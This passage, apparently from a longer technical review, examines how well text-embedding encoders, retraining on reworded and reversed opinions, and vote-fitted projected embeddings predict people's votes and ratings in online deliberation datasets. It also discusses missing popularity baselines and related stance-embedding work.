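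Comparing two encoders gives the inference some support. On hard triplets, e5-large-v2 beats BGE-large by 20 points, but on real votes it leads by only 1.2. So BGE-large, which gets almost every reversal wrong, predicts votes nearly as well as e5-large-v2, which gets a quarter of them right. Both encoders' predictions could depend mostly on wording. Alternatively, reversals may be so rare in real discussions that handling them well barely improves the predictions. The inference is least convincing for Sentence-T5-XL, which does best on both tests.

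A more direct test would use real triplets in which the liked and disliked statements share the same number of words with the anchor. If accuracy fell to 50% on these, shared vocabulary would be the likely source of the signal. Blair and colleagues do not report such a test. Even this test would not settle the role of other parts of the nuisance component, such as which aspect of an issue a text discusses. Someone who writes about rents may well care most about rents and approve more statements about them. This kind of closeness does not show which side a person takes, but it may be a sound reason to expect approval.

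### How well would popularity predict the same votes?

An encoder may also score above 50% without capturing anything about the individual. Some statements appeal to nearly everyone, and a sensible, plainly worded one may lie close to most participants' texts. We need a baseline that ranks the statements only by overall popularity to find out how much the distance from a person's own text adds.

Always choosing the more popular statement can be a hard baseline to beat. Suppose 60% of voters approve one statement, 40% approve another, and their votes on the two are independent. Then 36% of voters approve only the first and 16% approve only the second. The rest vote the same way on both and produce no triplet. The baseline is therefore right for 36 of every 52 voters who produce a triplet, or 69%, which is higher than the best unmodified encoder's average.

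Methods that predict missing votes usually separate the two effects. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) describes one that learns a general level m, a number for each user (iᵤ), a number for each comment (iₙ), and further factors for both (fᵤ and fₙ). In the usual form of this model, the predicted vote is

m + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ · fₙ

Here iₙ is the comment's popularity. Only the last term allows two people to rank comments differently. A fair test of embedding distance would therefore measure how much it improves predictions once iₙ is known.

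Blair and colleagues report no popularity baseline for any of the 11 datasets. They also don't report how accuracy changes when each participant gets somebody else's text as their anchor, which would be another simple check. The 81.1% on the first abortion survey is especially hard to interpret without these checks, because all the participants rated the same five statements and a single fixed ranking of the five might also predict many of their preferences.

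Another of their experiments does provide evidence that distance captures differences between people. They averaged the embeddings of each Remesh participant's comments and used these averages to sort participants into 3, 5, 8 or 10 clusters. They compared how often people approved comments from their own cluster and from the others. With Sentence-T5-XL, approval was on average 5.6 percentage points higher for comments from a person's own cluster. With randomly assigned clusters, the difference was never more than half a point.

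Popularity should largely cancel out in this comparison, because a comment that everyone likes raises both the approval within its author's cluster and the approval that other clusters give to outsiders. The 5.6 points are therefore reasonable evidence of a real but modest connection between what people write and what they in particular approve.

By topic, the average difference was 8.4 points for campus protests, 5.6 for foreign intervention and 2.7 for the right to assemble. The right to assemble nevertheless had the highest triplet accuracy, at 69.9%. On that topic, 23 of the 25 models scored between 65% and 71%, including several that did little better than guessing on the other topics. One would expect this pattern if much of the accuracy there came from comments that most people like, but confirming that would require a popularity baseline.

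An encoder may also score better on the Remesh data by recognising which question a comment answers. The right-to-assemble dataset contains 1,445 texts by 295 people, so it must combine answers to several questions. Revel and colleagues list ten questions for the two sessions on protests, ranging from what makes a protest inappropriate to why the participant has never attended one. People who vote for "I always have to work" are reporting a shared circumstance more than a shared opinion, and such answers may be approved at a different rate from answers about policy.

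### Other tests on votes and survey answers

*A semantic embedding space based on large language models* (Lee, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2024) compares distance with a baseline that ignores the person. It uses votes from Debate.org, a website where users argued for or against a motion and others voted on the debate. The study, later published in *Nature Human Behaviour*, covers about 60,000 motions and 40,000 users. It turns each vote into a sentence, "I agree with the following" or "I disagree with the following" plus the motion, and places each user at the average embedding of their sentences. For a new debate, it predicts that the user will take the side whose sentence is closer to the user's position.

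With an unmodified Sentence-BERT encoder, this method predicted 56.5% of the votes correctly. Always choosing the side that was more common across the debates predicted 53.2%, so distance added 3.3 points. Retraining the encoder on votes raised accuracy to 59.0%. The task is harder than predicting votes within one discussion because the motions range from religion to whether Batman could beat Spiderman, and a user's earlier votes may have nothing to do with the new debate.

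Even the gain of 3.3 points may come partly from the wording of the sentences. The two options in a debate differ only in the word "agree" or "disagree". If someone usually votes for motions, their average is made up mostly of "I agree" sentences, so it could be closer to the "agree" option whatever the motion is about. The method would then be predicting how the person usually votes. The unmodified encoder scores only 0.527 on a measure that gives both sides equal weight, which suggests that it predicts one side much better than the other.

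Lee and colleagues also tested triplets of these sentences. The unmodified encoder ranked only 37.6% of the held-out triplets correctly, worse than guessing. The preferred sentence was a view that people who held the anchor's view often accepted too, frequently on another subject. The other sentence could be the anchor with "disagree" in place of "agree", or a view common among people who held that opposite position. Like the hard triplets, many of these triplets therefore included an opponent's view worded almost the same as the anchor.

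Survey answers allow a test without anchors. Ma and Powell (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Predict Associations Among Human Attitudes?*, asked 376 American adults how far they agreed with 64 statements on many subjects. For each pair of statements, they compared how strongly people's answers were correlated with the cosine from text-embedding-3-large. The correlation between the two measures was 0.33, so cosine accounts for about 11% of the variation in how strongly answers are correlated. Some of the strongest correlations were between statements with little in common. For example, people who wanted the government to prioritise climate change also tended to think that more guns are bad for society (a correlation of 0.58).

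Similar statements were still useful for prediction. For each of the 64 statements, Ma and Powell trained a statistical model to predict a person's answer from their answers to three others. The model predicted exactly the right one of five answers 47.7% of the time using the three statements with the highest cosines, and 44.4% of the time using the three most strongly correlated statements among those with cosines below 0.20. The baseline was 29.4%. The dissimilar statements gave better predictions for 24 of the 64 statements. Cosine only helps to choose which answers the model uses, and the model learns from other people's answers whether agreement with one statement means agreement or disagreement with another.

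Ma and Powell ignored the sign of the correlation between answers, so a pair of statements that nobody accepts together counts as strongly linked, just like a pair that people always accept together. These cases are opposites for a model that treats closeness as endorsement, but the 0.33 does not measure whether cosine can tell them apart.

The raw cosine between two statements may reveal little about whether people who accept one will accept or reject the other. Personality questionnaires illustrate this because they often include reverse-keyed items, for which agreement counts against the trait. Someone who accepts "I enjoy parties", for example, should tend to reject "I avoid crowds". *semanticfa* (2026) reports that the cosines between 50 standard personality items are all positive, ranging from 0.394 to 0.938, and that pairs of oppositely keyed items for the same trait average 0.58.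 However, *Neural network embeddings recover value dimensions from psychometric survey items* (2025) reports that embeddings of survey questions recover the dimensions of people's values about as well as human data do. An encoder can be good at identifying questions about the same value and still place a statement and its opposite close together.

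## Does retraining on reworded and reversed opinions help?

If an encoder places a statement next to its opposite, it can be retrained on many such pairs to separate them. Blair and colleagues do this with a method they call decorrelated preference tuning, which trains on hard triplets, where matching texts by shared wording gives the wrong answer. Retraining raised Sentence-T5-XL's accuracy on hard triplets from 48.3% to 80.0%, but its accuracy on real votes and ratings rose only from 65.2% to 68.6%.

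### Writing the examples

Blair and colleagues collected 2,000 political and social issues from Kialo, an online debate site, and from the data behind the Habermas Machine, an AI mediator that drafts statements for groups that disagree. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from Anthropic, wrote five short opinions on each issue, ranging from strong support to strong opposition. GPT-4o then wrote a reworded version and a reversed version of each opinion, using the same prompt as for the test triplets, producing 10,000 hard triplets.

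Some of these triplets are doubtful. The prompt requires the middle opinion in each set of five to be "genuinely ambivalent", so about a fifth of the anchors have no clear opposite. In the rewrite prompt's example, the anchor is "Renewable energy must be prioritized above all else" and the reworded version describes dependence on fossil fuels as "our greatest threat". Someone who prioritizes renewable energy because it is cheap might well reject the reworded version.

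### A light update to the encoder

For a triplet with margin m (the reworded text's cosine with the anchor minus the reversed text's), the loss is

log(1 + e^−m)

This is the Bradley-Terry model with cosine as the utility. In the legal/illegal example, m is −0.05 before retraining and the loss is 0.72. The retrained encoder ranks the two texts correctly by a narrow margin, with a cosine of 0.81 for the reworded text and 0.79 for the reversed one, so m is +0.02 and the loss is 0.68.

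The program retrains the encoder with LoRA, a technique that keeps the original weights fixed and adds a small correction to some of the matrices that combine information from different words. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices. One run uses 750 triplets in 46 steps and takes less than 20 minutes on a single processor.

### Why training lowers the weight on wording

Theorem 1 in Blair and colleagues explains why this should reduce the encoder's reliance on wording. It starts from the split of the cosine margin into a preference part, Δ_B, and a nuisance part, Δ_T. (B is a matrix that can weight the preference directions differently.) The nuisance part has a weight λ, which is 1 for ordinary cosine. The average loss, or risk, is

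R(λ) = E[ log(1 + e^−(Δ_B + λΔ_T)) ]

where E is the average over triplets. The theorem assumes that, among triplets with the same preference parts, Δ_T is never positive on average, and that for some of them the average is negative. In other words, wording tends to favour the wrong text. It then follows that

R(λ) < R(1) for every λ with 0 ≤ λ < 1

The proof has two steps. The first finds the slope of the risk at λ = 0, which is

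R′(0) = −E[ Δ_T / (1 + e^Δ_B) ]

The factor 1/(1 + e^Δ_B) is positive and depends only on the preference parts. Since Δ_T averages zero or less for any given preference parts, and less than zero for some, the slope at λ = 0 is positive. The risk is convex in λ because it is an average of losses that are convex in the margin, and the margin changes linearly with λ. Its slope therefore never decreases, so the risk rises all the way from λ = 0 to λ = 1.

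The theorem is about the loss on hard triplets, not votes. It doesn't require the preference part to favour the right text, so it can't guarantee that more triplets end up in the right order. It also assumes that B stays fixed as λ changes, whereas real training can change both.

### Why training has to stop early

The slope is still positive at λ = 0, so a weight slightly below zero lowers the risk further. In the earlier three-vector example, where the preference part was +0.18 and the nuisance part was −0.364, the loss is 0.79 at λ = 1, 0.61 at λ = 0 and 0.46 at λ = −1. On hard triplets alone, the best scorer would therefore count shared wording against a statement.

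That would cause errors in a real discussion. If the text that agrees with the anchor also repeats its words, the nuisance part is +0.364. With λ = −1 the margin is 0.18 − 0.364 = −0.184, and the scorer picks the wrong text. Blair and colleagues therefore stop training long before the loss levels off. They can't tell from the loss when to stop, because a triplet with a margin of +0.5 still pushes on the encoder about three-quarters as hard as one with a margin of −0.05.

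Too strong an update seems to reduce accuracy. When they made the corrections four times as wide, accuracy on real votes fell to 63.8%, below the original encoder's 65.2%. They think the extra capacity overwrote useful parts of the encoder. A negative weight on wording could also explain the drop, and they don't report accuracy on hard triplets, which would help distinguish the two explanations. Sparacino and colleagues saw a related problem, a loss of topic accuracy after retraining. It was worst for Instructor-XL, where the share of results that took the requested side but were about another claim tripled to 22.6%.

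The triplets are synthetic, but real votes probably helped to decide when to stop training. Blair and colleagues chose the learning rate and the number of triplets by accuracy on a validation set. For one variant of the method, they state that this set came from the same 11 datasets, and the main version appears to have used it too. A community with no votes would have to use settings chosen on other topics, which might not suit its own.

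### Large gains on reversals, small gains on votes

They retrained four encoders, with five runs each:

| Encoder | Real votes, before | After | Hard triplets, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence-T5-XL | 65.2% | 68.6% | 48.3% | 80.0% |
| e5-large-v2 | 60.4% | 63.0% | 26.7% | 78.7% |
| BGE-large-en-v1.5 | 59.2% | 61.1% | 6.3% | 32.8% |
| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 57.8% | 58.6% | 8.2% | 27.4% |

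The retrained e5-large-v2 handles reversals almost as well as the retrained Sentence-T5-XL. But it predicts votes less well than the original Sentence-T5-XL, which got only half of the reversals right. So Sentence-T5-XL's advantage in predicting votes doesn't come mainly from how it handles reversals.

The average gain of 3.4 points also depends heavily on the smallest datasets, since more than half of it comes from four Polis conversations with 19 test participants between them. Without these, the average gain is 2.3 points. Accuracy by triplet fell on three datasets: from 69.7% to 65.9% on chatbot personalisation, from 69.2% to 61.9% on universal basic income, and from 69.9% to 69.5% on the right to assemble. When every participant counts equally, accuracy rises slightly on all three. The basic-income figures come from five people. The fall on chatbots may not be stable either, since in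 the one run that Blair and colleagues compared triplet by triplet, the encoder went from wrong to right on about as many chatbot triplets as it went from right to wrong.

Across all 442 test participants, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points, from 65.6% to 67.6%, and the median gain was 0.9 points. Predictions improved for 51.6% of participants, stayed the same for 17.2% and got worse for 31.2% (about 138 people). Chance alone would very rarely produce such an uneven split, so the improvement is real. In Bowling Green, accuracy rose by 7.5 points when averaged over triplets but by 0.7 points when averaged over people, so most of the 7.5-point gain must have come from a few people who voted a great deal.

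Retraining also raised the rank correlation between cosine similarity and participants' ratings in the three surveys, from 0.44 to 0.61, from 0.42 to 0.54 and from 0.25 to 0.39. These correlations pool everyone's ratings, so an encoder could raise them partly by moving popular statements closer to everybody. Popularity should matter much less in the test that sorts Remesh participants into clusters by their comments. In that test, the extra approval people gave to comments from their own cluster rose from 5.6 to 6.7 percentage points.

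### Which feature of the examples matters?

To see what each half of a hard triplet contributes, Blair and colleagues had GPT-4o write two easier versions for 2,000 of the anchors: a near copy with the same stance and an opposing text in new words. They then retrained Sentence-T5-XL on each combination:

| Text that agrees | Text that disagrees | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | Near copy | 68.5% | 79.9% |
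| Near copy | Near copy | 66.8% | 78.9% |
| New words | New words | 66.0% | 74.1% |
| Near copy | New words | 64.3% | 71.1% |
| No retraining | | 65.2% | 48.3% |

The standard method, in the first row, does best on both tests. Training on near-copies that reverse an opinion helps more than training on rewordings that agree with it, but vote prediction is better with both.

In the fourth row, wording favours the correct text, the opposite of what Theorem 1 assumes. Accuracy on hard triplets still rose by 22.8 points, nearly three-quarters of the gain from the standard method. A lower weight on wording can't easily explain this rise. Training on pairs with opposite stances must also have strengthened the stance signal, which the theorem treats as fixed.

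That row uses the settings that suit hard triplets. Blair and colleagues separately searched for the best settings for triplets in which stance and wording agree, and reached 67.0% on real votes and 59.3% on hard triplets. Training can therefore achieve about half of the gain on votes without breaking the link between stance and wording.

They also swapped the right and wrong texts in some of the training triplets. With 10% swapped, accuracy on votes barely changed (68.5%) and accuracy on hard triplets fell to 77.1%, so a modest number of bad rewrites does little damage. With half swapped, accuracy returned to its starting level, 65.6% on votes and 48.6% on hard triplets. This rules out the possibility that training on political opinions was enough by itself to improve the encoder. Changing the wording of GPT-4o's prompt made little difference, and so did changing the model. Rewrites by Claude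 Sonnet 4.6 gave 68.1% on votes and 80.3% on hard triplets.

### The errors that remain

GPT-4o sorted 913 of the retrained encoder's errors on real votes and ratings into six categories. It attributed 61.0% to surface similarity, 20.5% to an anchor that revealed too little about the person's view, and 16.9% to subtle differences in values. In Bowling Green, where comments are short, anchors that revealed too little accounted for 73% of the errors, compared with 6% in the surveys. No encoder can recover a preference that a person's text doesn't hint at, and Blair and colleagues suggest helping participants write more.

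The 61% figure for surface similarity is harder to interpret. GPT-4o was given the person's preference and had to pick an explanation from a fixed list, with no option for a statement being more popular or better argued. Blair and colleagues also don't report sorting any correctly ranked triplets. If the less-liked statement shares wording with the anchor just as often in those triplets, the 61% doesn't show that wording caused the errors.

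### Encoders trained on stance for other purposes

Earlier researchers taught embeddings about stance mainly to classify or search texts. In *TATA*, Hanley and Durumeric (2023) built a classifier that labels a passage as for, against or neutral towards a named topic. One component places passages with the same label close together whatever their topic, so it can put a text in favour of a carbon tax beside one in favour of abolishing it. A second component represents the topic. Together they achieved an F1 score (a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms) of 0.771 on unfamiliar topics, compared with 0.723 for the best earlier system. Hanley and Durumeric did not design the distances inside the classifier to measure agreement between people.

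In *I love pineapple on pizza != I hate pineapple on pizza*, Ghafouri, Such and Suarez-Tangil (2024) retrained all-mpnet-base-v2 to search large collections of posts by opinion. They used debates from Kialo, where users attach arguments for and against to each claim. The training moves supporting arguments towards the claim and opposing ones away from it. Before retraining, the cosines of agreeing and opposing pairs had almost the same distribution, with a divergence of 0.004. Retraining with LoRA, a lighter update, raised the divergence to 0.44 and lowered the encoder's correlation with human similarity scores from 0.83 to 0.80. Updating every weight raised the divergence to 0.71 but lowered the correlation to 0.63.

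One test used tweets by members of the US Congress. Among tweets with a cosine similarity above 0.70 to "Abortion is healthcare", retraining raised the share by Democrats from 76% to 91%. For "Abortion is murder", with a threshold of 0.60, it raised the share by Republicans from 67% to 80%. But at the same thresholds, the retrained encoder found only 47 tweets instead of 129 for the first query, and 15 instead of 141 for the second. Part of the improvement may come from this greater selectivity, and the original encoder might also have done better with a stricter threshold.

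This encoder scored 58.5% in the test on real votes, and Blair and colleagues conclude that it doesn't work well for their task. But its starting point explains most of the difference. The untuned all-mpnet-base-v2 scored 57.8%, and decorrelated preference tuning raised it only to 58.6%. The two methods predict votes about equally well when they start from the same encoder.

Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *SparseCL*, set out to find passages that contradict a query, for uses such as fact-checking. Their training treats contradictions as positives and paraphrases as negatives. Instead of cosine, it uses the Hoyer sparsity of the difference d between two embeddings,

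H(d) = (√D − ‖d‖₁/‖d‖₂) / (√D − 1)

where D is the number of dimensions, ‖d‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries and ‖d‖₂ is the ordinary length. In four dimensions, the difference (1, 0, 0, 0) has a sparsity of 1, and (½, ½, ½, ½) has a sparsity of 0. The idea is that a contradiction changes a few aspects of a text sharply, while a paraphrase changes many aspects a little. To search, one adds a multiple of this sparsity to the cosine from a separate, ordinary encoder.

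Blair and colleagues scored the SparseCL encoder by its cosine alone, which reached 57.2%. Xu and colleagues trained the encoder for its sparsity, so this result is weak evidence about their method. A fairer test would rank statements by ordinary cosine *minus* a multiple of the sparsity, since the aim here is to avoid contradictions.

Banerjee and Usbeck (2026), in *MOLDCAST*, found a weakness in how researchers test such methods. They replaced the learned part of every query with an average over all queries, so this part of the score depended only on the passage. On a benchmark with contradictions written by GPT-4, SparseCL kept 63% of its advantage over plain cosine, because GPT-4's contradictions have a recognisable style. They then built a benchmark from real Wikipedia edits in which every sentence is the right answer to one query and the wrong answer to another, so style doesn't help.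 On this benchmark, SparseCL ranked the contradiction above the query's paraphrase only 12.1% of the time.

Hard triplets could have the same weakness. The reversed text is always the wrong answer, and GPT-4o wrote the training and test examples from the same prompt. An encoder might therefore score higher by recognising the slightly odd sentences that reversal produces, such as the one saying that religion has a place in politics "if we truly want to be free". This can't explain the whole gain, since the encoder trained without any near-copy reversals still reached 71.1%. A stricter test would also use each reversed text as an anchor, with the original opinion as the wrong answer.

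### Taking a side and approving a statement

The experiment with swapped labels also shows that performance on hard triplets is only loosely connected to performance on real ones. After Blair and colleagues trained the encoder with 90% of the labels swapped, it ranked the reversed text higher in 83% of hard triplets. It still ranked 61.2% of real triplets correctly, which was better than 22 of the 25 unmodified models.

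Exact reversals are rare in real discussions, which probably explains much of this. If retraining raised accuracy by 31.7 points on the triplets that depend on a reversal and left the others unchanged, the gain of 3.4 points would mean that about one real triplet in nine depends on one. In most of the others, the two statements might take the same side, concern different parts of the issue or differ in how sensible they sound.

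An argument can also support a claim without being acceptable to everyone who holds that claim. On Kialo, "employers are greedy" could count as an argument for a higher minimum wage, and training would move its embedding towards that claim, but many people who want a higher minimum wage would vote against the statement. People on both sides might approve a proposal to review the wage every year, and it isn't obvious where an encoder that pushes the two sides apart should place that proposal.

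Contradiction is usually all or nothing, while approval comes in degrees. The encoder that Banerjee and Usbeck built detects changed numbers well, but it treats 6 and 7 as no closer than 6 and 90. That may suit a fact-checker, but someone who wants a minimum wage of $15 will probably mind $16 much less than $50.

Some topics don't divide people into two sides. In the chatbot survey, for example, a participant may welcome some kinds of personalisation and object to others. The encoder from Ghafouri and colleagues ranked only 36.4% of the triplets from this survey correctly, compared with 60.4% for the encoder they started from. The survey had six statements and 30 test participants, so misplacing one or two popular statements could account for much of that drop.

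## Can votes reveal a space in which distance follows preference?

Decorrelated preference tuning, which doesn't fit the encoder to anyone's votes, improves vote prediction by only 3.4 points. When people have already voted on a topic, their votes can show which differences between texts matter to them. Blair and colleagues use votes to find a few directions in the embedding space and measure distance only along those. This raises accuracy from 65.2% to 77.6% on real votes and ratings.

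Political scientists have long estimated positions from votes. In *A Spatial Model for Legislative Roll Call Analysis* (1985), Poole and Rosenthal presented NOMINATE, a program that estimates the positions of legislators, and of the options they vote on, from votes alone. Such a model can't predict votes on a new bill, because the bill has no position until somebody votes on it. Gerrish and Blei therefore predicted each bill's position from its wording in *Predicting Legislative Roll Calls from Text* (2011), using 4,447 bills and 1.8 million votes from the US Congress. In *Text-Based Ideal Points* (2020), Vafa, Naidu and Blei estimated senators' positions from their choice of words, without using votes. These positions correlated with vote-based ones at 0.88 for speeches and 0.94 for tweets. Blair and colleagues, and Lee and colleagues in their study of Debate.org, start with an encoder that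 already gives every text a position, and use votes to reshape the space.

Both text and votes can misplace a politician. Vafa and colleagues' text-based method placed Jeff Sessions, a conservative senator, near the centre partly because he attacked DACA, a programme for immigrants who arrived as children. Liberals mention DACA far more often than conservatives, and the model relies on word counts, which don't show whether the speaker approves. Bernie Sanders's vote-based position moved to the right because he joined 30 Republicans in voting against a bill to limit surveillance. He thought the bill did too little, while most of them thought it did too much.

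### One map for people and statements

Let ψ(x) be the unmodified encoder's embedding of a text x. The projected embedding is Lᵀψ(x), where L is a table of weights. With Sentence-T5-XL, ψ(x) has 768 entries and the projected embedding has 20, each a weighted sum of the original 768. The utility of a statement x for a person who wrote a is

U(x) = −‖Lᵀψ(a) − Lᵀψ(x)‖²

The same L applies to people's texts and to statements. The distance is the weighted one described earlier, with M = LLᵀ. For each topic, a program fits a separate L by adjusting the weights until the Bradley-Terry model gives the recorded preferences a high probability. The encoder doesn't change.

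In the earlier three-vector example, a suitable map would keep the stance coordinate, multiply it by 5 and drop the two wording coordinates. The anchor and the reworded text would both land at 1.5 and the reversed text at −1.5. The reworded text would have a utility of 0 and the reversed text −9, so the reworded text would have a more than 99.9% chance of being preferred. Fitting the map to votes would favour this result if people approve statements on their own side whatever the wording, because distances along the wording coordinates would then only worsen the predictions. In the real legal/illegal example, a projected embedding gives the reworded text a similarity of 0.99 with the anchor and the reversed text −0.74.

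The map did better than both the unmodified and the retrained encoder on every topic:

| Dataset | Unmodified | Retrained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 81.1% | 81.8% | 88.3% |
| Abortion, second survey | 70.5% | 76.4% | 85.5% |
| Chatbot personalisation | 69.7% | 65.9% | 76.7% |
| Campus protests | 65.8% | 67.5% | 76.9% |
| Foreign intervention | 61.1% | 65.6% | 67.0% |
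| Right to assemble | 69.9% | 69.5% | 74.9% |
| Seattle minimum wage | 60.7% | 69.8% | 74.6% |
| Bowling Green | 57.6% | 65.1% | 72.2% |
| Brexit | 56.4% | 68.4% | 83.4% |
| Canadian electoral reform | 55.5% | 62.5% | 75.7% |
| Universal basic income | 69.2% | 61.9% | 78.4% |

The largest gains are on Brexit and Canadian electoral reform, which have only a few test participants. Without the four smallest Polis topics, the projected embedding averages 77.4%, still 9.4 points above the unmodified encoder.

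The map also got 81.1% of hard triplets right, although the program had fitted it only to real votes and ratings. That figure is an average over topics, so the 13 triplets from Seattle count as much as 100 from a larger topic. Weighting every triplet equally would give roughly 79%, close to the retrained encoder's 80.0%. A linear map can't add information to an embedding, so the unmodified encoder's embeddings must already contain a good deal of information about which side a text takes, even though ranking by cosine gets only 48.3% of these triplets right.

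### How many dimensions and how many votes?

Blair and colleagues tried maps with between 1 and 100 dimensions. Average accuracy on real votes rose at first and levelled off at about 20 dimensions. This plateau doesn't show how many dimensions opinion on a typical topic has. The average includes topics with as few as five statements, and four dimensions can represent any rankings of five statements if one can place the people and statements freely. Each extra dimension also adds 768 weights to estimate from the same votes, so accuracy may stop rising because there are too few votes to estimate them well.

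Votes in Congress can be modeled with fewer dimensions. Gerrish and Blei (2012), in *The Issue-Adjusted Ideal Point Model*, report that a one-dimensional model reproduces 98% of the votes it was fitted to in the House of Representatives in 2009 and 2010. But it reproduces only 80.0% of the votes of Ron Paul, a Republican who consistently opposed American military involvement abroad. Their own model lets each legislator's position shift from issue to issue. Fitting a separate L for each topic also allows for differences between topics, but it still gives everyone in a discussion the same weights.

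About 50 labelled triplets on a topic were enough, on average, for the map to become more accurate than the retrained encoder, and accuracy stopped improving at around 1,000. One person who approves ten statements and rejects five could supply all 50, but a map fitted to that person alone might not work for anyone else. The programs also used validation votes to choose their settings, which the 50 probably don't include. The result is encouraging for organisers with little data, but it doesn't establish how many participants they need.

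### How much of the gain comes from popularity?

Blair and colleagues divided each dataset by participant, so the map is tested on people whose votes were not used to fit it. But many of the test statements also appear in the votes used for fitting, and in the abortion surveys all of them do. The map could therefore improve its score by learning which statements people generally like.

It can do so even though the formula has no term for popularity. Suppose that in one projected dimension the participants' own texts and the well-liked statements all lie near 0, while the disliked statements lie near 2. This dimension lowers everyone's utility for a disliked statement by about 4, whatever their opinions. It works like the extra coordinate for quality described earlier, and a program that can combine 768 original dimensions has a good chance of finding something close to it.

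The standard model of votes in a legislature keeps popularity separate. As Vafa and colleagues set it out, the chance that legislator i votes for bill j is

1 / (1 + e^−(αⱼ + xᵢηⱼ))

Here xᵢ is the legislator's ideal point, ηⱼ is the bill's polarity, which measures how strongly it favours one side, and αⱼ is its popularity. Comparing the full model with one that uses only αⱼ shows how much the ideal points add. Blair and colleagues don't report this comparison for the projected embedding, so we don't know how much of the 77.6% depends on the person.

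The hard triplets are some evidence that the map does more than measure popularity, since nobody had voted on the rewritten texts. But a score that favoured the majority's side would also do well on them. If 70% of the anchors took that side, the score could get 70% of the triplets right.

The test that sorts Remesh participants into clusters is less affected by popularity, and there the map's advantage is small. People's extra approval for comments from their own cluster averaged 6.6 percentage points with the projected embedding, 5.6 with the unmodified encoder and 6.7 with the retrained one. The 95% confidence interval for the projected embedding's improvement over the unmodified encoder runs from −1.3 to +3.1 points, so there may have been no improvement. On campus protests, the extra approval rose from 8.4 to 10.7 points, which suggests that the map captured real differences between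 people. On the right to assemble, it rose only from 2.7 to 2.8, although triplet accuracy had risen by 5 points. Popularity could easily account for most of that rise in accuracy.

A stricter test would hold out statements as well as people, because both keep changing in a live deliberation. In 2011, Gerrish and Blei held out only the bills, predicting how legislators in their training data would vote on new ones.

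### Is distance the right formula?

The projected embedding assumes that the map is linear, that people and statements share it, and that utility depends on distance. Blair and colleagues relaxed each assumption in turn and refitted the model:

| Formula | Real votes | Hard triplets |
|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, shared linear map | 77.6% | 81.1% |
| Squared distance, shared nonlinear map | 73.5% | 66.5% |
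| Squared distance, separate linear maps | 77.0% | 73.7% |
| Inner product, shared linear map | 77.9% | 73.3% |

The nonlinear map is a small neural network. It could represent the bus passenger who minds paying a dollar too much but not a dollar too little, which no linear map can do. It could also closely approximate any linear map, so its lower scores don't show that preferences are linear. Blair and colleagues conclude that the network overfits, meaning it learns accidental features of the votes it was trained on. With more votes, it might score higher than the linear map.

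Separate maps allow someone to prefer another participant's statement to their own, which a shared map rules out. The two approaches differ by only 0.6 points on real votes, which gives little reason to choose between them. The shared map scores 7.4 points higher on the hard triplets, but these define the right answer as the text that restates the person's own opinion, so they can't test whether people like their own statements best. That definition favours a shared map, which automatically puts an exact copy of someone's text at distance zero, whereas separate maps would have to learn this from votes.

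The inner product, which represents the directional theory that people want a forceful statement on their own side, predicted real votes as well as distance did. The similar results are not very surprising because, as shown earlier, the squared-distance formula ranks texts by an inner product plus a term for each text that is the same for everyone. Applied to a legislator's choice between passing and rejecting a bill, the formula has exactly the form of the standard vote model, with the shared term as popularity. Votes that fit the model therefore can't show whether legislators care about distance or about direction and popularity.

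The inner product that Blair and colleagues tested has no separate popularity term, but it can produce the same effect. Texts on the same topic have much in common, so the participants' embeddings may all share a part m. The term ⟨Lᵀm, Lᵀψ(x)⟩ then adds the same amount to everyone's utility for x.

On hard triplets, the inner product scored 7.8 points below distance. This shows only that the distance formula carried over better from these votes to GPT-4o's rewrites. It isn't evidence for proximity theory over directional theory, because both predict that people will prefer a text on their own side to its opposite. Blair and colleagues suggest that the length of a statement's projected embedding may encode its quality, which the inner product ignores. Their own breakdown of the hard triplets doesn't fit this explanation well, because in nine of the eleven datasets the length term on average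 favoured the wrong text. Distance may instead have done better because, during fitting, the length term absorbed popularity and left the other directions freer to represent stance.

Testing the two theories against each other requires choices where their predictions differ, such as one between a mild statement close to the person's position and a forceful one farther out on the same side. Tomz and Van Houweling designed their candidates to create such choices. Such pairs may be rare or hard to identify in ordinary deliberation data.

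Accuracy also can't distinguish distance from squared distance, since both put a person's statements in the same order. But the two formulas predict different choice probabilities. Take one pair of statements at distances 1 and 2 from a person, and another at distances 4 and 5. If utility is minus the distance, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that the person will choose the nearer statement 73% of the time in both cases. If utility is minus the squared distance, it predicts 95% for the first pair and more than 99.9% for the second. One could compare these predictions with the votes, but Blair and colleagues report only how many triplets each formula ranks correctly.

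### Fitting the map to a retrained encoder

Blair and colleagues also fitted the map to embeddings from the encoder they had retrained on reworded and reversed opinions. Accuracy rose only from 77.6% to 78.0% on real votes, but from 81.1% to 87.4% on hard triplets. Among the small Polis topics, accuracy rose by 8.1 points on Brexit and fell by 6.3 on universal basic income. On the seven larger topics, average accuracy on real votes was 77.4% before retraining and 77.6% after. Once a topic has enough votes, retraining barely helps predict those votes, though it could still help when a new statement closely copies an old one and reverses its meaning.

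Their explanation is that, in real discussions, some directions that encode wording are correlated with preference, so a map fitted and checked on real votes will tend to include them. These directions cause errors when wording and stance conflict. Retraining weakens these directions before the program fits the map.

To look for such directions, Blair and colleagues compared the 20 dimensions of the map fitted to the original encoder with the 20 fitted to the retrained one. They matched the directions of the two spaces as closely as possible and computed the cosine of each pair. Averaged over the topics, the best match had a cosine of 0.95, the median was 0.80 and the worst was 0.17. So the maps are largely similar, but each has a few directions of its own. Blair and colleagues think that the original encoder's extra directions carry wording, but they didn't test this directly. They also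 don't report how much the weakest directions differ between two maps fitted to the *same* encoder from different random starts, which might be just as much.

### Do the distances match how much people like a statement?

A working-paper version of Poole and Rosenthal's 1985 article opens with a quotation warning that scales of this sort seem to define an ordering but not intervals.

The nearest evidence on amounts comes from three surveys in which participants rated statements from 0 to 6. Blair and colleagues computed the rank correlation between these ratings and the similarity of each statement to the participant's own texts:

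| Survey | Unmodified | Retrained | Projected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion, first survey | 0.44 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Abortion, second survey | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.72 |
| Chatbot personalisation | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.33 |

The correlations pool everyone's ratings, so they depend partly on whether different people give similar ratings at the same level of similarity, which makes them more demanding than triplet accuracy. But a rank correlation measures only order, so it can't show that a gap of 0.2 means twice as much as a gap of 0.1.

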